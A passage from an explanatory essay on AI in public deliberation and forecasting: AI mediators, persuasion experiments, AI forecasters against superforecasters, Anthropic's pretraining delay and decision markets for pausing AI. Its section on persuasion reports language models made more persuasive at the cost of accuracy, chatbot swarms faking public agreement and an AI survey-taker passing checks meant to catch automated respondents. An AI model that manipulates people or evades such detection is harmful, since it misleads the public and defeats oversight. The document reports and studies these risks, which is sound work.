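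Another objection is that the participants never meet. The Dallas weekend made Democrats and Republicans feel warmer towards each other, and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen this human side of deliberation instead of bypassing it. However, people who do not face the group have less reason to hide an unpopular opinion. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure. The 2026 follow-up acknowledges that trust between participants may matter when they later have to carry out what they agreed, but leaves the question open.

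The mediator could also be biased. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards one answer moved towards that answer, and found no significant link. In their assembly, support rose both for encouraging national pride and for easier asylum, so the shifts did not all favour one political side. These findings are reassuring about the system they built, but a dishonest operator could still bias the outcome by deleting drafts they disliked before the simulated election, even if the vote on the remaining drafts was fair. Publishing all the drafts and predicted rankings would make that easier to detect.

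### Persuasion and fake participants

A model that predicts what wording people will accept would also be useful to someone trying to manipulate them. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with language models about political issues. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more so. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

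The same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that chatbots had changed voters' opinions of real candidates. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters about 10 points. Participants had agreed to these conversations, so campaigns would probably have less effect on people who can close the chat.

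Chatbots can also persuade people to moderate their views. In an experiment with 811 Americans, researchers instructed a chatbot to move people towards the middle of the scale on support for Ukraine, and it succeeded. If people converge after an AI-mediated discussion, that does not prove they reached their views freely. Organisers would need to show what instructions the AI had and whether it favoured any outcome.

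Some participants on open platforms may also not be real people. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* that swarms of AI accounts could maintain consistent identities, coordinate with one another and fake public agreement. The paper described what the technology allows and did not count attacks on consultations. The usual defences look weak. Sean Westwood reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that an AI survey-taker passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents.

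Bridging makes some attacks harder and others easier. Fake accounts that all support a statement cannot get it to the top of a Polis ranking if real groups reject it. They can, however, block a statement that real people like. In the earlier Polis example, Statement X had 70% support in both groups and a score of 0.48. If 50 fake accounts joined, all voted against X and ended up in a group of their own, the score would become:

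0.48 × (1 ÷ 52) = 0.009

X would still have the support of 56% of all accounts, but it would fall far down the ranking. The ranking rule lets a small minority keep a statement's score low, even if that minority consists of fake accounts. Matching the participants' stated age and neighbourhood to the population would not expose the fraud, because whoever controls the accounts can enter whatever details the organisers want to see.

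A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery is much harder to flood with fake accounts if organisers draw names from real households and members attend in person. Fort Collins, Colorado, used one to decide what to do with the site of a demolished stadium. Twenty residents met for 30 hours and proposed a mixture of uses. The sample was tiny, but other residents could verify that its members were real people. Lukensmeyer reports that 67% of voters then supported the group's plan, against 45% for a rival proposal on the same ballot.

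Lotteries give less protection when organisers draw members from online panels, as in Meta's forums, because fake people can join the panel first. Lotteries also don't stop campaigns from persuading members, who go home between sessions. A campaign that persuaded ten of the 99 members of Ireland's assembly would have shifted the vote by about ten points. With so few people to reach, a campaign could easily afford to have a persuasive chatbot talk to each member individually.

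Organisers can reduce the risk by collecting ideas on an open platform and having an assembly chosen by lottery decide among them. Fake accounts could still submit proposals, but repeating a bad idea need not give it more weight if the assembly reads the arguments and ignores the vote totals.

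## AI as forecaster: the 2026 contests with people

Readers usually can't judge an AI's forecast until the event happens, whereas people can object when an AI mediator misstates their opinion. Researchers therefore test AI forecasters the way they test people, by scoring them on many questions that will soon have answers. In 2026 the best systems did about as well as professional forecasters on such questions, after losing to them badly a year earlier.

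### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, run by a program that takes it through a research routine. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial from the summer of 2026 in which Scott Alexander asked a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it estimated 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

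Cassi AI, whose system ranked first among the machines in one of the contests described below, uses a longer process. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. The program then collects documents and removes any that are old or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before producing the final forecast.

Metaculus runs simpler bots for comparison. Each receives a news summary and the resolution criteria. Before giving a probability, it must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and a scenario that would lead to each answer. The instructions add that "the world changes slowly most of the time".

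Developers usually run a model several times because its answers vary. Suppose five runs give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 40%, and the model misread the deadline in the run that gave 40%. The average is 13%, but the median is 7%. Using the median limits the effect of that mistake, though it would not help if every run had misread the deadline.

Some developers then recalibrate the result with the kind of correction that Le fitted to market prices, if the system's past forecasts were too close to 50% or too extreme.

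### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Since 2024 Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, usually ten. The organisers pick the bots by their results on other questions and hide the professionals' forecasts from them. They take the median of each team's forecasts on Yes/No questions and compare the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened:

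score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15. Zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
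| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −7 to 6 |

The last interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives for the difference between the teams. A gap that small could easily be chance, and so could the improvement since spring. The large change came between mid-2025 and early 2026.

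The spring interval limits how far ahead the professionals could plausibly have been, although failing to find a difference does not prove that the teams are equal. At the interval's lower end, the bots would have given about 57% to outcomes that the professionals gave 60%, a difference that would affect few decisions.

The professionals were still stronger individually. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. As a team, they also had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

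The Metaculus Cup is held each season, is open to anyone and has about fifty questions. In spring 2026, two people finished ahead of Preseen's bot. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten positions. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won for the first time.

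The win is weaker evidence than the team contests. With so few questions, luck matters a lot. One of Preseen's bots that had done well in spring was 40th partway through the summer. The scoring also rewards early forecasts, which are easier for a program than for someone with a job. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has an interest in its success, compares results like these to exhibition matches.

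### What parity meant on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with 500 questions per round. Half come from data series such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. The other half, which the institute calls market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still ahead of AI. It noted that the election forecaster Nate Silver had expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one or two. Cowen's guess was much closer. On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up.

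It used "parity" to mean that it could not statistically distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, but the margin was too small to show that it was better.

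The human forecasts dated from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems answered later sets, so the institute had to adjust the scores for differences in question difficulty. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, criticized the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although teams that discuss their forecasts and update them do better. The company has a commercial reason to say this, but the point is sound. The Metaculus contests avoid the problem of outdated human forecasts because both teams forecast the same questions in the same season.

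### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters a price for each market question, taken ten days before their answers are due. A system can therefore score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

A high correlation does not prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with an accurate price. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, instead calculated what a pure copier would score. ForecastBench converts Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty, into an index:

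index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100. The table gives scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models lack the research tools that competitors use, so their poor score without the market price does not show that the best systems would also do poorly without it. But even when given the price, the baseline models did worse than if they had just repeated it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, because with so many tests a few entries would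 look skilled by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying prices therefore does not explain why Cassi's system kept up with the superforecasters. The more serious problem is that both sides saw prices, so their tie is poor evidence of how either would do on a question no market covers.

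The Financial Times tested an AI system on forecasting US Federal Reserve decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and it cited Polymarket and a tracker of futures prices in its explanations. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters were more confident than the AI or the market, putting the chance of a cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but one correct forecast of 100% instead of about 92% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be better evidence.

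### How far the results carry to new questions

Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus breaks down its published results by how novel or emotionally charged the questions were. Metaculus does break them down by format. In spring the bots scored −2.51 on Yes/No questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on questions with a numerical answer, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Format also doesn't show how novel a question is, since "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will there be a nuclear war?" are both Yes/No questions.

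The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because they often concern novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that the institute's examples included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, a question anyone can approach with a table of past temperatures. Dominus found that half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already thought the answers nearly certain. Some of the other questions may have been novel, but the overall score would hide a failure on them.

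Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) provides some of the material for a test on charged questions. It presents forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and Metaculus users. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, a subject on which few Americans are neutral. However, the experts forecast only six of the events, far too few to rank the forecasters.

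AI's advantage may well shrink on questions with no close precedent. De Neufville thinks AI's main strength is how quickly it can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. Without a close precedent, it can still collect dozens of partial analogies, but it has to judge which of them matter. Instructing it to favour the status quo would improve most forecasts but make rare breaks with the past harder to foresee.

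Alexander wrote in November 2026 that researchers still need to learn how AI's success declines on less traditional questions. Both people and machines have done badly at forecasting AI progress, expecting too little of it.

### The treaty that two systems thought unlikely

Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Many people in his movement had recently put money and effort into such a treaty, and he admitted to an "uh oh" moment, but he chose not to believe the estimates. He thought these systems were not good at this kind of question, and recalled that AI experts had forecast AI better than superforecasters had.

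He also conceded that this looked bad, because he had rejected the systems the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his view of the world. His hopes gave him a motive to find fault with the forecast, but his objection could still be right, and the systems' agreement is only weak evidence against it.

A second opinion is most useful when its errors are independent of the first. If several forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* of them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

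*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Two forecasters with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.05 independent ones, so the second adds almost nothing. Even a thousand forecasters are worth only two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5. Nobody has published the correlation between FutureSearch and Preseen on questions like the treaty, so the 0.9 is only an illustration.

AI forecasters' errors are probably highly correlated, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text and forecasting systems search many of the same news sources. Metaculus also gave all 65 of the bots it compared in spring essentially the same instructions, including the line about slow change. Developers know about the problem, and the best open-source bot in that contest includes xAI's Grok because its errors are less correlated with the other models' errors.

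On ordinary questions, the bots' errors are not identical. The top spring bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots eventually made the forecasts worse, and in summer all 274 together scored −12.08. Many of those bots were weak, so that result reflects their quality as well as any shared errors.

The treaty is a different case because both systems may have started from the same historical comparison. If each starts from how rarely rival powers accept intrusive inspections, each will give the treaty a low probability, whether or not that is the right comparison. A cautious human superforecaster might do the same. The systems could well be right, since such a treaty would need two suspicious governments to agree and technology that works. But if they share a starting point, the second low forecast adds little evidence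 to the first. Readers would learn more from the analogies each system used, or from a forecaster who started from a different comparison.

The forecast could also affect the outcome. If campaigners believed the 1% and gave up, the treaty would become less likely.

### What AI adds and what it could displace

A government that hires human superforecasters may pay tens of thousands of dollars and wait weeks for an answer. It could ask an AI system a thousand questions for $8,000, at $8 each. It could also ask the same novel question in twenty wordings to check whether the answers change, which few human panels would tolerate. AI can also read material that most forecasters would skip. De Neufville reports that Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

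An AI forecaster also has no party to support and no bet to protect, so it gains nothing from a dishonest settlement, unlike the men who threatened Emanuel Fabian over a missile report. But a model can pick up political bias in training, and one that relies on market prices can reproduce the traders' emotional reactions. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. An AI that relied on those futures prices would have overreacted too, even if emotion played no part in its own reasoning.

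Widespread copying would also slow the correction of wrong prices. In a simple example, a contract trades at 40 cents when the public evidence, properly read, supports 70%. If every bot puts 90% of the weight on the price and 10% on its own reading of the evidence, they will all forecast 43%. Their bets would push the price to 43 cents, then to about 46 cents in the next round. After ten rounds it would still be below 60 cents. That delay is harmless for a question about next year, but not during a bank run or in the days before a war.

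AI traders could also discourage people who find new information. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that it had since used up the easy profits there while rivals with similar systems competed for the rest. Prices presumably improved as a result. However, if about 3% of Polymarket's traders really produce its accuracy, some of them may leave once AI takes most of the profit. The loss would be small if they only read public documents faster than others, but larger if they telephone local officials or visit ports, because AI cannot search for a fact that nobody has published.

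Whether AI will pull far ahead of people is also disputed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that good human forecasters are already near that limit. The results so far fit this view, but they would look the same if AI were passing the human level and still improving. Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, has found no decisive argument against their prediction and thinks the answer should be clear within two years.

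In the meantime, organisers can preserve some independence by asking human forecasters to commit to an answer before they see a market price or an AI's estimate. They could also ask AI systems for one forecast made without the market price and one made with it, and publish the two side by side. If the two differed widely on a new question, readers would know how much of the final forecast came from traders.

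## Could these mechanisms guide a decision to slow AI development?

Even a forecaster who ignored market prices and other people's opinions could not tell an AI company whether to slow down, because that also depends on what a slowdown would achieve and how much delay people would accept. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had decided to slow down by delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

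### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no specific incident prompted the delay, and Amodei will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and related work, while smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

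In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop to AI development. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible, but that companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start, so a prediction market on whether the delay was genuine would have no independent way to settle.

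The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is about 6% of the six weeks, presumably because research continues in the meantime.

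Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is describing how much of its lead Anthropic risks, while Lifland is describing how much later dangerous AI arrives. Neither figure measures how much safer the next model will be, although the purpose of the delay was to make it safer.

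The 14-day wait may matter more because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland's group estimates that keeping it in place throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For legislation, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and the group wants a much longer slowdown.

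### Facts, effects and values

The decision to delay combined three kinds of question.

| Question | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Could a foreign government steal the model's weights? | Tests, or later events |
| Effect | How much would six weeks lower the chance of a serious incident? | A comparison of two futures, only one of which will happen |
| Value | How long may new medicines be delayed to make AI safer? | No test or later event |

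People with the same values may disagree about slowing down because their forecasts differ. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China would allow, and so favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international deal.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example of a forecast that would justify continuing development. In his example, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if a careful company moves quickly, but 60% if it stops and a rival moves quickly instead. Stopping alone would therefore make a good outcome less likely. If the percentages were reversed, a company with the same values would have reason to stop.

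### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's cancelled market, described decision markets in 1999 and later named a form of government based on them "futarchy". *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* explains that under futarchy, voters would decide which outcomes they want and how to measure them, traders would bet on which policy would do best by that measure, and the government would choose policies based on the market prices.

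*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each possible action, together with a rule for turning their forecasts into a decision. An AI company considering a pause would need two markets. Traders in the first would bet on whether a serious incident will happen within a year if the company pauses, and traders in the second would bet on the same question if it does not. Once the company decided, the exchange would cancel the market for the rejected option and refund the bets. The simplest rule is to choose the action whose market has the lower price.

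Hanson's *Conditional Markets* uses the example of moving troops to show that an exchange can also obtain a conditional price without refunds. Suppose one contract pays if the company pauses and an incident follows, and another pays if the company pauses. Dividing the first contract's price by the second's gives the chance of an incident given a pause.

### How accurate prices can give bad advice

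Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Based on confidential tests, the company pauses development of 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A dangerous model causes an incident 30% of the time without a pause and 15% of the time with one. A safe model causes an incident 1% of the time either way. Traders know all these figures but cannot see the test results.

Accurate prices would then be:

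given a pause: (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 10.3%

given no pause: (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.5%

An official who took these prices as advice would never allow a pause, since incidents look four times as likely after one. But always pausing would give an incident rate of 3.8%, and never pausing 6.8%:

always pausing: 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 3.8%

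never pausing: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8%

The prices are misleading because the company pauses mainly when it has found something worrying. Two thirds of the models it pauses for are dangerous, compared with about one in nineteen of the others. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this to a fallacy about vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and healthier in other ways. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D helps only a little.

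Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he shows that it can make a market recommend keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss, but argues that such reversals are rare in the cases he examined. They may be much more common in AI safety, where a company would normally base a pause on private evidence of danger.

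### Random decisions

A company could remove the bias by letting chance decide in a small share of cases and counting bets only in those. Since a random pause reveals nothing about the model, the two prices would be 3.8% and 6.8%. However, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that a decision maker who randomises must sometimes take an action that the forecasts rate as worse. The paper instead proposes scoring people on their forecasts of an observable stand-in for the result, so that their rewards do not depend on the action chosen. For a pause, this would require a measure that tracks the danger and that the company can observe whether or not it pauses.

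Hanson suggests a less burdensome form of randomisation: randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that an organisation would otherwise adopt. If the change is a pause, the company would sometimes train a model immediately although it had decided to wait. In the example, models trained this way would cause incidents 20.3% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the models it did pause for. The comparison correctly favours pausing, but each overruled pause roughly doubles the risk of an incident, which few governments would knowingly allow.

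Randomly adding pauses for models that the company would have cleared is safer than randomly rejecting pauses. The incident rate for those models would fall from 2.5% to 1.7%, which would also show that pausing helps, and the only downside would be delay. In either experiment, the exchange would have to treat the random cases separately, as a reader of Hanson's post pointed out. If it pooled the models whose pauses were randomly rejected with all the others trained without a pause, the price given no pause would rise only from 2.5% to 2.8%.

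Random cases would also be very rare. A company that trains two frontier models a year and randomises 5% of its decisions would expect one random case in ten years. Traders have little reason to research a contract that will almost certainly end in a refund.

### Trading until the decision

Hanson's other fix is to get the company's information into the price before the company decides. He would clearly announce when the decision will be made, let people with inside information trade, and measure prices over a short, known period just before the decision. If bets by the company's staff revealed that the model was dangerous, the prices would move to 15% with a pause and 30% without, and the advice would be right.

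Dynomight objects that traders will anticipate the new information. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser reveals which kind B is before trading closes, then flips the coin with the higher price and pays $1 for heads.

Coin A is the better choice on the initial evidence. But a trader should pay more for B, because the bet is certain to win if B turns out to be the good coin, and the organiser refunds it if B turns out to be the bad one. When a Manifold user ran this experiment, the price of B rose to about 90%.

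In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased, but he attributes the bias to new information that appears after traders set a price and before somebody decides, a sequence organisers can avoid. In the Manifold experiment, the prices pointed to the right decision by the time the market closed. If an organisation isn't sure when it will want to decide, Hanson would run a new market just before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

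A prediction market suits Anthropic's position quite well. In January the company could begin training or wait longer, and a market held just before that decision could include both options. The company must also not act on information that the market price doesn't reflect, which is a harder condition to meet. Its staff may run new tests until the last day, and publishing the results for traders could help thieves or rivals.

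Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts cannot solve the problem in a market that cancels bets when the price closes below a cutoff. Traders' profits don't depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so two people who disagree only about those cases would bid the same amount. The theorem doesn't rule out Hanson's repairs, which change who knows what and when.

Even a well-timed market may attract too little money. Suppose the contract on an incident after a pause trades at 10 cents and someone thinks it is worth 8. Selling it means setting aside 90 cents for a year to gain 2 cents on average, and only if the company pauses. A savings account paying 4% would earn 3.6 cents on the same money. Traders who correctly bet that AI would kill everybody could never collect their winnings, so a market would have to use smaller incidents instead.

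### Asking an AI for a causal forecast

Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that people could ask an AI forecaster what an action would cause, even if nobody could ever score the answer. He reasoned that an AI forecaster, unlike a conditional market, has no bets to refund if the action is never taken. He later reported that experts connected with the Forecasting Research Institute were not enthusiastic about relying on such a prompt.

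They preferred to build a causal forecast from conditional ones by adding more variables. In the pause example, one variable, whether a model is dangerous or safe, is enough. The forecaster estimates the chance of an incident separately for each type, then weights the results by how common that type is among all models rather than among the paused ones. The resulting chance of an incident is 3.8% with a pause and 6.8% without. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which would be too many for a human panel but would only increase computing costs for an AI.

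The method fails if the forecaster leaves out the variable that drove the decision. In a decision to pause AI development, that variable is likely to be a confidential test result, which forecasters can't find in public documents.

There is little evidence on how well AI answers such questions. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the task. The experts thought AI had improved but was still worse than top superforecasters, and they would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person.

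The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real AI company. But a game has fixed rules, so success there would only be a first step.

Alexander sees AI policy and grantmaking as promising uses, because people who work on AI safety already take forecasts seriously. But human and machine forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. If they expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do, they will also underestimate the value of pausing now.

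### Staff who already know

Hanson's fix depends on bets by insiders, the people employers and regulators least want betting. WIRED reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Such bets can reveal a company's plans, much as soldiers' bets can reveal military plans.

The Anthropic delay shows how valuable inside knowledge could be. Some staff must have known about it before the announcement, and anyone who knew and bought contracts on a later training date would have been betting on something already decided. Anthropic had been listed since 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay. It is unknown how much of the rise was due to the delay, and a share price measures expected profit, not safety.

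Executives pose another risk, because they could bet and then choose the action that makes their bets pay off. A company could instead run an internal market where selected staff trade for small prizes and those who make the decision are barred. US intelligence agencies ran a similar market on a classified network. Publishing the market price might reveal company secrets, but keeping it private would leave the public dependent on the company's word.

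### What an assembly could decide

In the pause example, pausing never makes an incident more likely, so following a market that counted only incidents would mean pausing for every model. Somebody has to decide how much harm a delay does. Pausing for every model would lower the chance of an incident by 3 percentage points per model, so preventing one incident would take about 33 pauses. If each lasted six weeks, the delays would total nearly four years, though they could be spread across several companies.

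Whether slowing AI development is worthwhile depends on how bad the incident is and what people lose by waiting. A citizens' assembly could reasonably answer that question. Its members could hear from patients hoping for AI-designed drugs and from people who might suffer in a cyberattack, and they could say how much risk they would accept to keep the American lead over China. Meta's forums with Stanford left that question out.

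An assembly may take too long. France's convention took four months, so an assembly called on 30 November would still have been meeting when Anthropic was due to resume. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Deliberative polls have taken only a weekend, once organisers had recruited people and prepared a briefing. An assembly could also set general rules in advance, such as what evidence should trigger a pause and how strong the evidence of safety must be before training resumes, though members would need to meet again as the technology changed.

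Secrecy is harder to deal with. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted version of a risk report, and an assembly that saw only such documents would be judging from edited evidence. Independent evaluators could examine the full evidence and answer members' questions. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But members would have to trust evaluators whose evidence they could not inspect, which takes more trust than believing a doctor whose claims other doctors can check.

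Companies also have no duty to obey an assembly. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei's concerns did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock-market listing, and adds that outside monitoring works in banking because regulators can impose serious penalties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

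An assembly's advice would carry more weight if a legislature had asked for it, as Ireland's parliament did on abortion. Amodei proposes a law under which the government could block dangerous training runs and a qualified agency could lengthen the waiting period. Lifland supports that blocking power but expects contested judgments because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. Lawmakers could ask an assembly how cautious the agency should be when the evidence is unclear, and require the agency to explain any departure from the assembly's advice.

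A national assembly would have no authority over companies abroad. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), Aviv Ovadya argues for representative deliberation across borders, including on global agreements about AI. An assembly with members from the United States and China could establish whether both publics would accept the same limits, but the two governments would still have to negotiate a treaty and find a way to verify compliance.
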